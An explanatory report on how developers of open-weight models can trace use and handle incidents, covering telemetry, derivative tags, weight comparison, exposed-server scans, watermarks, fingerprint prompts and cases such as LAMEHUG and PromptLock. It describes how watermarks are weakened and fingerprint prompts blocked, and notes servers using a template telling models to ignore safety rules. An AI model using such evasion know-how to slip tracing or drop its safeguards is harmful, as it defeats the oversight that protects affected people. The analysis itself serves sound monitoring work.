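If Ollama adopted Go's design, the app could count how often it loaded each model, how many queries it answered and how often it crashed, and keep the totals on the user's machine. If the bookkeeper opted in, the clinic's weekly report might show 200 queries to gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI, like anyone else, could use the combined figures in a public dataset to see how many participating machines still ran an old version with a known flaw. A download count shows only that people still download that version.

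The name of a model can be sensitive, as with the small model for people newly diagnosed with HIV. TRL reports the name of a training program only if the program is part of TRL, and records anything that users wrote themselves as "other". Ollama could likewise name only widely used models, group the rest, and add random noise to the published totals, but developers of small models would then learn almost nothing.

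OpenAI still wouldn't learn what people use the model for. The app could sort prompts by topic on the user's machine and upload only the totals, but the bookkeeper might reasonably object to a program that reads patients' letters for this purpose, even if the text never leaves the clinic.

Collecting more reports wouldn't correct for the people who don't opt in. Suppose 80,000 hobbyists and 20,000 organisations use the app, and 10% of the hobbyists but only 1% of the organisations opt in. The dataset covers 8,000 hobbyists and 200 organisations, so organisations are 20% of the users but only 2.4% of the data. Doubling both opt-in rates would leave that 2.4% unchanged. A developer could correct the imbalance only by learning the true mix of users from another source, such as a survey.

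People who misuse a model have the strongest reason not to opt in to reporting. Turning it on by default would catch a few careless ones, but anyone determined to avoid it could remove the reporting code, because vLLM, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's client library are all open source.

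## Can use be traced without collecting data from users?

Many people who use open-weight models leave public traces, whether or not their software sends data to anyone. They upload models they have altered, leave servers open to the internet and publish text that a model wrote. A developer can study these traces without receiving anyone's prompts. It can also study how people use its own hosted services, and use information that users volunteer. All of this evidence is incomplete, and collecting some of it would reduce users' privacy.

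### Declared derivatives

Uploaded derivatives are the easiest trace to find. *Economies of Open Intelligence* doesn't count a model as a derivative if it copies only another model's design, because it doesn't inherit the weights. On Hugging Face, the uploader can name the parent model in a tag. The tag for a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b would begin with `base_model:finetune:` and end with the name of the original, so OpenAI can search for models with that tag.

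*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members. The IBM model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are compressed copies. The other 128 derivatives descend from two of those fine-tunes, so a developer that counted only direct children would miss most of the family.

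A derivative often shows what someone wanted to use the model for, which a download record doesn't. If someone uploads a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned on letters about unpaid bills, OpenAI can tell its intended purpose from the name and description, but not whether anyone has used it. The loss of privacy is small, because the uploader chose to publish the model.

The tags are optional, however, and Hugging Face doesn't verify them. When Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues examined the platform for *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), fewer than 30% of its models had a parent listed. Some of the rest presumably had no parent, because their makers trained them from scratch. Other tags are incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) identified 167,089 models whose uploaders named a parent but not the method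 they used to alter it. Hugging Face's family-tree display omits these models.

An analyst can recover some of the missing links between derivative models and their parents by reading the models' descriptions. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program collected every model name in a derivative's description, and the correct parent was among them in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases.

### Comparing weights

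If the uploader names no parent, or the wrong one, an analyst can look for the parent by comparing the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, while the weights of two models that started from different random numbers have almost nothing in common, even if the models' designs are identical. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads weights from the same positions in two models and measures how well they match, with 1 being a perfect match. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

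The tool reads 100–300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes. Hugging Face listed 441,895 text-generation models on 23 November 2026, according to Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*. If each model took up 15 gigabytes, downloading them all in full would mean transferring about 6,600 terabytes, compared with 44–133 terabytes for only the parts the tool reads.

Ritch's own method also works on models of different sizes and designs. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another costs about $30 in computing, not counting download time. Ritch checked 101 declared parents and found two that appeared unrelated to the models listed as their descendants. In a few other cases, the declared parent was a relative but not the closest one. For example, eight fine-tunes tagged as descendants of Qwen3-1.7B were almost identical to the base version of that model, which Alibaba publishes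 separately. The sample was small, but it suggests that missing tags are a bigger problem than false ones.

Both methods miss distillation, in which a new model is trained on another model's answers and picks up its behaviour without inheriting any weights. Heavy alteration can also hide a real descendant. Ritch's method rates Llama 3.2 1B as nearly unrelated to Llama 3.1 8B, even though the smaller model is a cut-down version of the larger one that then went through long distillation. Ritch did not test the method against anyone trying to hide a model's origin.

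Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than failing to detect a related model, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. They cite a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had based its Pangu model on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it. The group's main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' weight statistics. Unrelated pairs typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, and the result is hard to interpret without that baseline.

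None of these methods can find an unpublished model. If the clinic fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b on its own letters and keeps the result on its computer, there is no tag to search for and OpenAI has no weights to compare. Horwitz and colleagues write that private repositories in companies and research labs contain many more models than public ones do. A developer can therefore learn a lot from public derivatives about hobbyists and researchers, but much less about businesses, which have more reason to keep their versions private.

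### Scans of exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. The owner can change one setting to let other computers connect, and if nothing else blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can then use the model.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for such servers with Censys, a company that maps computers connected to the internet (hosts). Over 293 days, they repeatedly contacted the Ollama servers they could reach and recorded which models were installed and what the servers could do. They published the results in January 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

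Most of these hosts appeared only briefly, and the researchers saw 36% of them exactly once. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations, so the total number of hosts greatly overstates how many servers were available at any one time. The researchers may also have counted the same laptop several times if they identified hosts by internet address, which home internet providers often change.

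Unlike download counts, the scan shows which models people have installed and kept. Meta's Llama family was the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, and the order was the same whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days. About 72% of the model copies used 4-bit compression, which makes a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. More than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other programs.

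There is less evidence about what the models are used for. Some servers revealed their system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard template that told the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers returned. Reuters reported that the researchers found potentially illicit uses including hacking, harassment, scams and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. SentinelLABS's report describes system prompts and settings rather than conversations, so this evidence probably shows what operators set the models up to do, not how often anyone used them that way.

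A scan like this would miss the clinic, which has no reason to change Ollama's default setting. It also misses servers behind a firewall and those that run vLLM or llama.cpp instead. It doesn't count queries on the servers it reaches or show who sent them. The people in the sample are also unusual, because they opened their servers, deliberately or by mistake. The researchers couldn't always tell what kind of network a host was on, and 16% or 19% of the classifications were empty, depending on the method.

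A newer estimate, from the security company Cyera, put the number of exposed Ollama servers at roughly 300,000 in May 2026, according to NewMaxx (2026). That is about 70% higher than the earlier figure, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because the earlier figure is a total over 293 days and Cyera's is an estimate of servers exposed at the time. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a study that also follows exposed servers over time, notes that outsiders can run, copy or delete the models on these servers.

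Scanning therefore intrudes on privacy more than it first appears to. A researcher who asks only for a list of models still collects internet addresses and sometimes private instructions from people who may not know that their server is open. Someone less careful could take far more. Cyera disclosed a flaw in older versions of Ollama that let an outsider read parts of a server's memory, including other users' conversations, with three requests. A developer could in principle get usage data this way, but only by breaking into other people's servers.

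### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. Someone who finds a text can use the watermark to check whether the model wrote it, without seeing the conversation that produced it.

In one common method, a secret key divides all the tokens a model can produce into a favoured list and the rest, and the division changes with each preceding token. The program that runs the model then makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens and calculate

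z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, p is the share of favoured tokens expected in ordinary text, and g is the number found. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies by chance.

Suppose 130 of a text's 200 tokens are favoured, when chance alone would favour half. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so z = 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one ordinary text in 50,000 would score that high. The same proportion in a shorter text is much weaker evidence. With 13 favoured tokens out of 20, z is only about 1.3, and roughly one ordinary text in eight would score at least that high.

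Watermarking text by favouring a list of tokens works when the developer runs the model. People who download the weights choose their own program for picking each token, so they can leave out the step that favours the list. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) therefore requires the developer to put the watermark into the weights before release.

One way to do this is to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, until it favours the same tokens without separate watermarking code. Another method, GaussMark, adds small, secret random numbers to some of the weights. To test a text, the developer uses the original model to calculate which changes to those weights would have made the text more likely, then checks whether they line up with the secret numbers.

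People who use open-weight models routinely alter them, which often weakens the watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested five watermarks on Llama 2 7B in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. Compressing the model or zeroing up to half of its weights made little difference. Merging it with the unmarked original did more damage, and further training of all its weights on general web text did the most. GaussMark's detection rate fell from 99% to 48% after 500 steps of such training and to 29% after 2,500. Training on mathematics problems did less damage. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing watermark was durable enough, even against users who aren't trying to remove it.

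A later method, *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025), does better by starting with GaussMark and training the model further to strengthen the signal without making the text worse. It detected 93–98% of 200-token texts while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. The watermark remained detectable after the compression, pruning and merging tested, and much of it survived 1,500 steps of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning, which did the most damage to the earlier watermarks, is a harder test than LoRA. Rewording the text also makes it harder to trace. The detection rate was about 84% after another program lightly reworded the texts and about 26% after heavier rewording.

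Even a false-positive rate of 1% is too high for searching the web. Suppose a model wrote 1,000 out of a million pages. A detector that catches 95% of them flags 950 pages correctly, but it also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only about 9% of the flagged pages came from the model. A developer could set a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more of the model's pages.

A watermark shared by all copies of a model does little harm to privacy, because it shows which model wrote a text but not who ran it. The developer can only test text it can obtain. If gpt-oss had a watermark, OpenAI could test one of the clinic's letters that a patient had posted online, but not letters that stayed between the clinic and its patients. Someone who wanted to check a private letter would have to reveal its contents to whoever held the watermark key.

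### Secret prompts

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), a fingerprint identifies a model rather than a text. Before release, the developer trains the model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt that nobody would type by accident. The prompts in the experiments mixed classical Chinese, Japanese names of Pokémon and random fragments of text, and the reply was the Japanese word for hedgehog. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on ten such prompts took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

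Suppose OpenAI had done this with gpt-oss and wanted to know which model ran the chatbot on an insurer's website. An OpenAI employee could type in one of the secret prompts. If the chatbot replied with the word for hedgehog, it was almost certainly running gpt-oss or a model derived from it. OpenAI would learn this without seeing any customer's messages, although the insurer might have preferred to keep its choice of model confidential.

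The fingerprint is of little use unless it survives fine-tuning. *Instructional Fingerprinting* tested 11 models by training them further on ordinary data, and the most reliable version of the method worked every time. That version requires access to the fine-tuned model's weights, so it can't be used on a model that is only available through a chat window. A second version needs only the model's answers. In 11 of 12 tests, the fine-tuned model still gave the right reply to all the secret prompts, and in the other it did so for three quarters of them.

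An operator who wants to avoid detection can block strange-looking prompts. Once somebody has used a secret prompt, the operator may also find it in the logs and train the model not to respond to it, which is a good reason to plant several. The developer also cannot test a model it cannot reach, like the one on the clinic's computer.

Developers don't seem to rely much on either technique. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models, including gpt-oss, and for several image and video generators. None of the reports mentioned watermarks, fingerprints or other ways to trace a model. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a technique without mentioning it, and a developer with a secret fingerprint would have some reason not to disclose it.

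### One mark for everyone or one for each person

A watermark can identify either a model or a single copy of it. If every copy of gpt-oss had the same watermark, a watermarked letter could have come from any of its users. But if Hugging Face gave each logged-in downloader a copy with a different watermark and kept a list of who received which, a letter that a bookkeeper wrote with the model could be traced to the bookkeeper's account. So could anything the bookkeeper had written with the model and published anonymously, for as long as the text and the list existed. This would be worse for privacy than an ordinary download record, which links a person to a model but not to what they did with it.

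Distinguishing the copies seems technically possible. Zhao and colleagues found that text marked with one key set off the detector for a different key about as rarely as ordinary text did. But false matches add up when there are many keys. With 100,000 downloaders and a false-positive rate of 1% for each key, any text would match about 1,000 people by chance. To keep the chance of any false match to 1%, the developer would need a false-positive rate of one in 10 million for each key. In the favoured-list example, a 200-token text would then need about 137 favoured tokens to count as a match, instead of 117.

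The scheme would also be hard to keep secret, because every copy would have a different checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and careful users compare their checksums with other people's. Two downloaders could average the weights of their copies, which would probably weaken both marks, as merging with an unmarked model does. The mark would also identify the downloader, who isn't necessarily the user. If a colleague copied the model from the bookkeeper's memory stick and wrote scam emails with it, the mark in the emails would identify the bookkeeper.

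For now this is hypothetical. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that developers of open models generally release a single version for everyone.

### Abuse on the developer's own service

A developer that also runs its open-weight model as a service can monitor that service and assume that people use copies elsewhere in some of the same ways. If DeepSeek's staff found people using its chatbot to write fake invoices, they could reasonably suspect that others were doing the same with downloaded copies. OpenAI doesn't host gpt-oss, but it can look at how people misuse ChatGPT.

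Monitoring a developer's own service can reveal kinds of abuse, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are, because people who know that a service is monitored have a reason to avoid it. Suppose a model has a million ordinary users and 1,000 scammers, and that half of the ordinary users but only a tenth of the scammers use the developer's service. The developer finds 100 scammers among 500,100 users, or 0.02%. Among the people running their own copies, the share is nine times as high, at 900 out of 500,900, or 0.18%. As with opt-in telemetry, the developer can't correct for this without knowing the true mix of users.

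Monitoring hosted use is most valuable before the weights are public, when the developer can still change its plans. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve its safeguards before wider release. Meta had the chance to do this with Muse Spark 1.2, which it first ran as a service. The early users of such a service lose some privacy, partly so that the developer can learn about later users it won't be able to monitor.

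### What users choose to report

Users can also tell the developer what they do with a model and what goes wrong. The bookkeeper could report that gpt-oss-20b sometimes invents payment dates, after removing the patient's name from the example. OpenAI would then learn the purpose, the fault and the circumstances together, which it couldn't get from a scan or a watermark. The bookkeeper decides what to disclose, so the privacy risk is low as long as the report isn't posted publicly with identifying details.

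Satisfied users rarely write in, so the reports aren't a fair sample even of ordinary use. Outside researchers look for faults more systematically, but some have reason to be cautious. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith. A developer that wants more reports could make that promise without compromising anyone's privacy.

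Reports can also go to someone other than the model's developer. If the clinic had downloaded a compressed copy of gpt-oss-20b from a hobbyist's page, the bookkeeper would probably complain there. The hobbyist might not know whether the compression or the original model caused the invented dates, and OpenAI would hear about them only if the hobbyist passed the complaint on.

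## How is an incident handled when nobody knows who runs the model?

An incident is an event in which a model's flaw or misuse causes harm or nearly does. If the bookkeeper's complaint about invented payment dates reached OpenAI, its staff would have to judge how serious the fault was, warn other users and correct it. They could do most of this themselves with ChatGPT, but with gpt-oss they would depend on people whose names they don't have.

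### Six steps, hosted and downloaded

Security teams already have a routine for incidents. NIST's current guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Under this guidance, as Inside Privacy explains, organisations detect an incident, respond and recover, then use the lessons to prepare better. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed similar stages for advanced AI models. Dividing the process more finely into six steps (detect, assess, notify, contain, repair and learn) makes it easier to compare a hosted model with a downloaded one.

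According to Microsoft, a company that hosts a model can detect trouble through odd patterns in the outputs, spikes in user reports, shifts in content-screening scores, and unexpected behaviour after an update. The developer of a downloaded model gets only the user reports that reach it.

Assessing an incident means finding out what went wrong, when it began and how far it spread. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises organisations to keep at least the prompts, the outputs, the model's calls to other tools, its searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each exchange. Hugging Face could reconstruct the July 2026 break-in, as Elastic describes, because it had records from its own systems. A developer has no such records for somebody else's copy of its model. Both the developer and outside researchers can still run the model to measure how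 often a fault appears, and the researchers can also examine the weights, which they can't do with a closed model. But the total harm also depends on how many times the model is used, which the developer doesn't know.

A host can email its customers or put a warning in the product, but this misses some people. For example, a host can write to an insurer that uses its model but not to the insurer's own customers. The developer of a downloaded model can post a warning on the model's page and hope that people come back to read it.

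Open-weight and closed models differ most in containment. The developer of a closed model can update its filters, revoke access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have recalled. It had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. Only whoever runs a downloaded copy can switch it off.

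A company can repair a hosted model for everyone at once by replacing it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer can't guarantee that users will adopt it. In return, users get more control over the model. A clinic that has tested gpt-oss-20b on its own letters can keep that version for as long as it likes, whereas a customer of a hosted model may find that the model suddenly behaves differently. The clinic can also repair the model itself, for example by adding a filter or training it further, without waiting for OpenAI.

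A host can learn whether a fix worked by comparing its logs from before and after. The developer of an open-weight model can see downloads of the new version rise and perhaps downloads of the old one fall, but it won't know how much harm the fix prevented. It can still use what it learned about the fault when it trains its next model.

### An invented flaw

Suppose a company called Larch publishes a model called Heron 2 on Hugging Face. Six months later, a hospital pharmacist reports that Heron 2 misreads decimal commas, so that a dose of 2,5 milligrams sometimes becomes 25. Larch tests it on 100 letters, finds the error in three and publishes a corrected version, Heron 2.1. It now wants to warn everyone who has the old version. Larch, Heron and all the figures in this example are invented.

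Hugging Face's records show 10,000 requests for Heron 2, made from 900 logged-in accounts and, without a login, from 2,000 IP addresses. These 2,900 sources may not represent 2,900 different people.

Hugging Face can email the 900 accounts, or 31% of the sources, but it has no email address for the other 2,000. It could ask their internet providers to forward a warning, but that would tell each provider which connections had downloaded a medical model, and many of the IP addresses would have been reassigned within six months. Both methods assume that Hugging Face still has the records, which is unclear from its privacy policy.

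Larch can't write to any of the users. If it buys the request-level log, it gets 2,900 codes with countries and regions but no contact details. It's better to ask Hugging Face to forward a warning to the 900 accounts, because that reaches the users without giving Larch their names.

If Larch had gated the model from the start, it would have the email address of everyone who downloaded it from Larch's page. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 anonymous downloaders would have accepted the gate and the other 500 would have found an ungated copy elsewhere. Larch could then write to 2,400 of the 2,900 sources, or 83%. It would also have held a list of 2,400 names for six months, including many people who tried the model once and deleted it. Turning on the gate after the pharmacist's report would not give Larch the addresses of people who had already downloaded the model.

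| Who has the flawed model | Can Hugging Face write to them? | Can Larch, without a gate? | Can Larch, with a gate from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 logged-in accounts | Yes | Only if Hugging Face forwards the message | Yes |
| 2,000 addresses without a login | No | No | Yes, for the 1,500 who would have registered |
| People who used a mirror | No | Only if the mirror's operator forwards the message | Same as without a gate |
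| People with private copies | Only through the original downloader | No | Only through the original downloader |
| Users of derivatives | Logged-in downloaders, if it can tell that the model descends from Heron | Only through the uploader | Same as without a gate |

People who used a mirror appear only in the mirror's records, if it keeps any. With BitTorrent there may be no operator to ask.

Private copies are a problem even when the original download is well documented. Suppose a technician at a hospital group downloaded Heron 2 once and installed it on 300 computers. Hugging Face can email the technician a warning, but if the technician has changed jobs, it may never reach the hospital group, because the platform has no other record of those computers.

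Derivatives are the hardest to deal with because somebody has to find and test them. If 40 people have uploaded versions of Heron 2 and 12 of them named it as the parent, Hugging Face can quickly find those 12. Finding the other 28 would require comparing weights. The flaw may also differ between versions. Someone who fine-tuned Heron on Spanish prescriptions may have corrected it by accident, while a heavily compressed copy may make the error more often. Larch can't repair these versions itself, and an uploader who wants the fix may have to repeat the fine-tuning on Heron 2.1. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at about the same time.

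### Would telemetry have helped?

If the programs that ran Heron reported the model's name and version, Larch could estimate how many machines still used Heron 2. Existing telemetry often leaves the name out, as vLLM's does. Even a report with the name wouldn't need to contain an email address, so Larch wouldn't know how to reach the machines' owners.

Sending information to users' machines is more useful for warning people than collecting information from them. LM Studio's app, for instance, already contacts the company to check for updates, and the reply could include a warning about Heron. If 1,000 machines still run the flawed version and 700 of them use a program that makes such checks, the warning could reach those 700 machines without anyone learning who uses them. If the program downloaded a list of all known flaws and compared it with the installed models on the user's own machine,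 its maker wouldn't even learn that Heron was there.

The other 300 machines might belong to hospitals that keep them offline to protect patients' data, and a wrong dose could do the most damage there. Telemetry that identifies models by name would also miss renamed derivatives.

Telemetry also wouldn't show which patients had received a wrong dose. To find them, someone has to reread the letters and Heron's answers, which only the hospital should have. If the hospital saved them, it can search for decimal commas and check the doses in an afternoon. The Cloud Security Alliance's advice on logging therefore matters as much to a hospital running its own model as to a large AI company. The group acknowledges that prompts often contain personal and confidential data, and it advises organisations to treat the logs as sensitive archives.

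### Llama and China's military researchers

Heron's users would be glad to hear from Larch, but people who misuse a model try to avoid its developer. The developer usually learns of the misuse only when something about it becomes public.

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes ChatBIT, a chatbot built by researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They made it by modifying a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence forbade military use. The report's main evidence was a June 2024 academic paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

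The case became known because the researchers published a paper about their own work, but Reuters didn't report on it until the start of November, more than four months later. A download record could at best have shown that someone in China had downloaded Llama, as many people there had done for ordinary reasons. The paper was far more informative, although it described a tool for potential military applications and didn't establish that soldiers were using it.

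Meta had no account to close and no way to disable the researchers' copy. It could object in public, refuse them access to later models if it could recognise them, or sue over the licence, though a case against a military academy in Beijing would probably have achieved little. Gating downloads would also have been a weak barrier, since an applicant can name a civilian university as their employer. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborated too much for China to be excluded from new developments, according to Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

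Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US government agencies use its models, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. The change had no effect on the copies in China.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

The closest thing to a recall of an open-weight model is removing it from a hosting platform. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generation model from 2022, disappeared from its original Hugging Face page in 2024. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a group of AI safety experts who had been questioning companies about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse called the removal a "major triumph" that came "seemingly in response to our questions". According to *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the Hugging Face page for a later copy, the publisher, RunwayML, took the original page down, so Hugging Face seems not to have banned the model.

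The effect on people looking for it was small. In a forum thread, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked Hugging Face to reset an apparently faulty licence approval, because the page showed only an error. Somebody replied that the repository no longer existed and recommended another with the same content.

Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for that replacement in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. These are probably 30-day counts, and automated downloads may account for much of both. Even so, the same files were clearly easy to get from the same platform more than a year after the removal. Other users had also uploaded copies, including one that Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* described as a mirror with no connection to RunwayML. DeepInfra, an inference provider, still listed the model in September 2025, so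 people could use it without downloading anything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* views removals more favourably, calling them a significant barrier to many casual malicious users because downloadable copies become harder to find. That may be true when a platform removes every copy it can identify. Hugging Face could find exact copies by comparing checksums, though slightly altering the file would defeat this. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, only the original page disappeared, and a casual user could get around that with the help of one forum reply.

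A model's page is the one place where its publisher can leave a message for people it doesn't know, so deleting the page also left RunwayML with nowhere to post a warning to them. aki0327 took the missing page for a technical fault. If RunwayML had removed the weights but left the page up with an explanation, anyone who followed an old link would have known what had happened.

Hugging Face had handled an earlier dispute over the same model in roughly that way. Stability AI asked it to take the model down, calling the model a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the repository as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request, and invited both companies to comment in public. Stability AI then withdrew the request. The mark was visible to every visitor, with or without an account, and nobody had to identify the model's users.

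### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Two malicious programs from the summer of 2025 used open-weight models, but one sent its prompts to a hosted service and the other ran its model locally.

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned of suspicious emails sent to government bodies. The attached program, LAMEHUG, collected documents from infected computers. It got its commands by querying Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's API, according to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025). According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services.

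Alibaba had made the model but had no part in these exchanges, so it saw none of them. Hugging Face could have learned much more. Cato Networks' *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025) estimated that the attackers had used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, each of which belongs to an account. Hugging Face also handled the prompts, although it says it keeps only short-lived debugging logs. The requests presumably came from the infected computers, so any IP addresses in those logs could have helped Ukraine find victims who hadn't noticed the attack. The tokens could have led to the attackers or to people whose tokens they had stolen.

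Hugging Face could also have cut the program off by revoking its access keys. Malware that relies on such keys stops working properly without them, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock (ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment). It ran gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, three weeks after OpenAI had released the model. ESET (2025) found the samples on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files people upload, and saw no sign of real attacks. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies PromptLock as a laboratory prototype that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues built to show what such software could do. ESET learned this because the researchers contacted the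 company.

No outside company had logs of PromptLock's prompts. OpenAI received none, and going by its privacy policy, neither did Ollama. The model's download might have been recorded, but the record would have looked like the bookkeeper's. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* notes that hosted services probably had logs to investigate and could have stopped a continuing campaign, while PromptLock's local model avoided both controls.

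A criminal who copied PromptLock's approach would not have to put the large model file on each victim's computer. Infosecurity Magazine describes a version in which the infected network connects to a remote server that runs the model in Ollama. The victim's security staff could notice that connection. If the attacker rented the server, the hosting company would have a customer record, but probably no copy of the prompts.

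An email led to the discovery of LAMEHUG, and an uploaded file led to the discovery of PromptLock. No AI company found either one by monitoring how people used its model, even though Hugging Face was handling LAMEHUG's requests. Hosting made more difference to what anyone could do after the discovery. Two cases, one of which never had a victim, are too few for a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that a company with logs will notice misuse before outsiders do.

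### Releasing in stages

A developer that can't recall a model can try to find its flaws while it still controls every copy. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. It then widened access and added an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Z.AI helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which presents the release as an example to follow, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

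If a partner had found Heron's decimal-comma error at that stage, one correction would have fixed every existing copy. But the partners could find only what they looked for, and a pharmacist might still have been the first to try a prescription with a comma in it. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of a model whose risks are unacceptable. They say the wider ecosystem has to respond if a developer discovers those risks only after release. In practice, that means platforms, inference providers and the people who run the model.

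### Advisories for people nobody can name

The makers of open-source software have dealt with unknown users for decades. When a researcher finds a security flaw in a widely used program, the usual practice is to tell its maintainers privately so that they can prepare a fix. The maintainers then publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and the version that corrects the flaw. A public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each known flaw a standard number. Many organisations use scanners that check their installed software against such lists and flag any matches, so the maintainers can warn these users without knowing who they are.

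Advisories like these already cover much of the software around a model. When Cyera disclosed the flaw in Ollama that exposed parts of a server's memory, owners of affected servers could compare version numbers and update, but those who never checked stayed at risk.

There is no equally settled system for flaws in the models themselves. In a report for NIST, Rao and colleagues found no agreed standards for reporting them, and one paper they reviewed pointed to the lack of a central body to receive such reports. A participant in one of their workshops said it was "unclear still" where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and who could act on a discovery. Public databases of AI incidents exist, including those of the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT, but each uses its own criteria. Participants also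 complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

Workshop participants also described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The comments of about 250 practitioners and officials are good evidence that people in the field don't know whom to contact, but they don't measure how often warnings fail to arrive.

Incidents are difficult to handle partly because models differ from ordinary software. A scanner can look for version 2.3 of a program, but a derivative of Heron may have any name its uploader likes. A software flaw is usually an error in particular lines of code, but nobody can identify the weights that make Heron get three letters in 100 wrong. People can also disagree about whether something is a flaw. One user may want a model to discuss drug doses, while another considers this dangerous.

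Larch could still publish something close to a software advisory. It could list the checksums of the flawed files and of the derivatives it knows about, and include a few test letters so that owners of other versions could check theirs. It could also give the error rate, point to Heron 2.1, and suggest a stopgap, such as changing decimal commas to points before the model reads a letter. Programs like Ollama and LM Studio could then compare the listed checksums with those of the installed models, on the user's own machine.

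The hospital would have to act on the advisory, and it would need staff who knew how. They could get some help from an incident response framework that an industry coalition issued in November 2025 for security teams that defend AI systems (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). The framework covers threats such as poisoned training data and prompts that hijack a model.

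If the hospital reported its own experience, whether or not the law required it, it would have to be careful about which details it included. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and descriptions of activity in an incident report can help outsiders identify users, even when the report names nobody. The pharmacist could send Larch a made-up prescription that triggers the same error, which would be just as useful as the real one for finding the fault.

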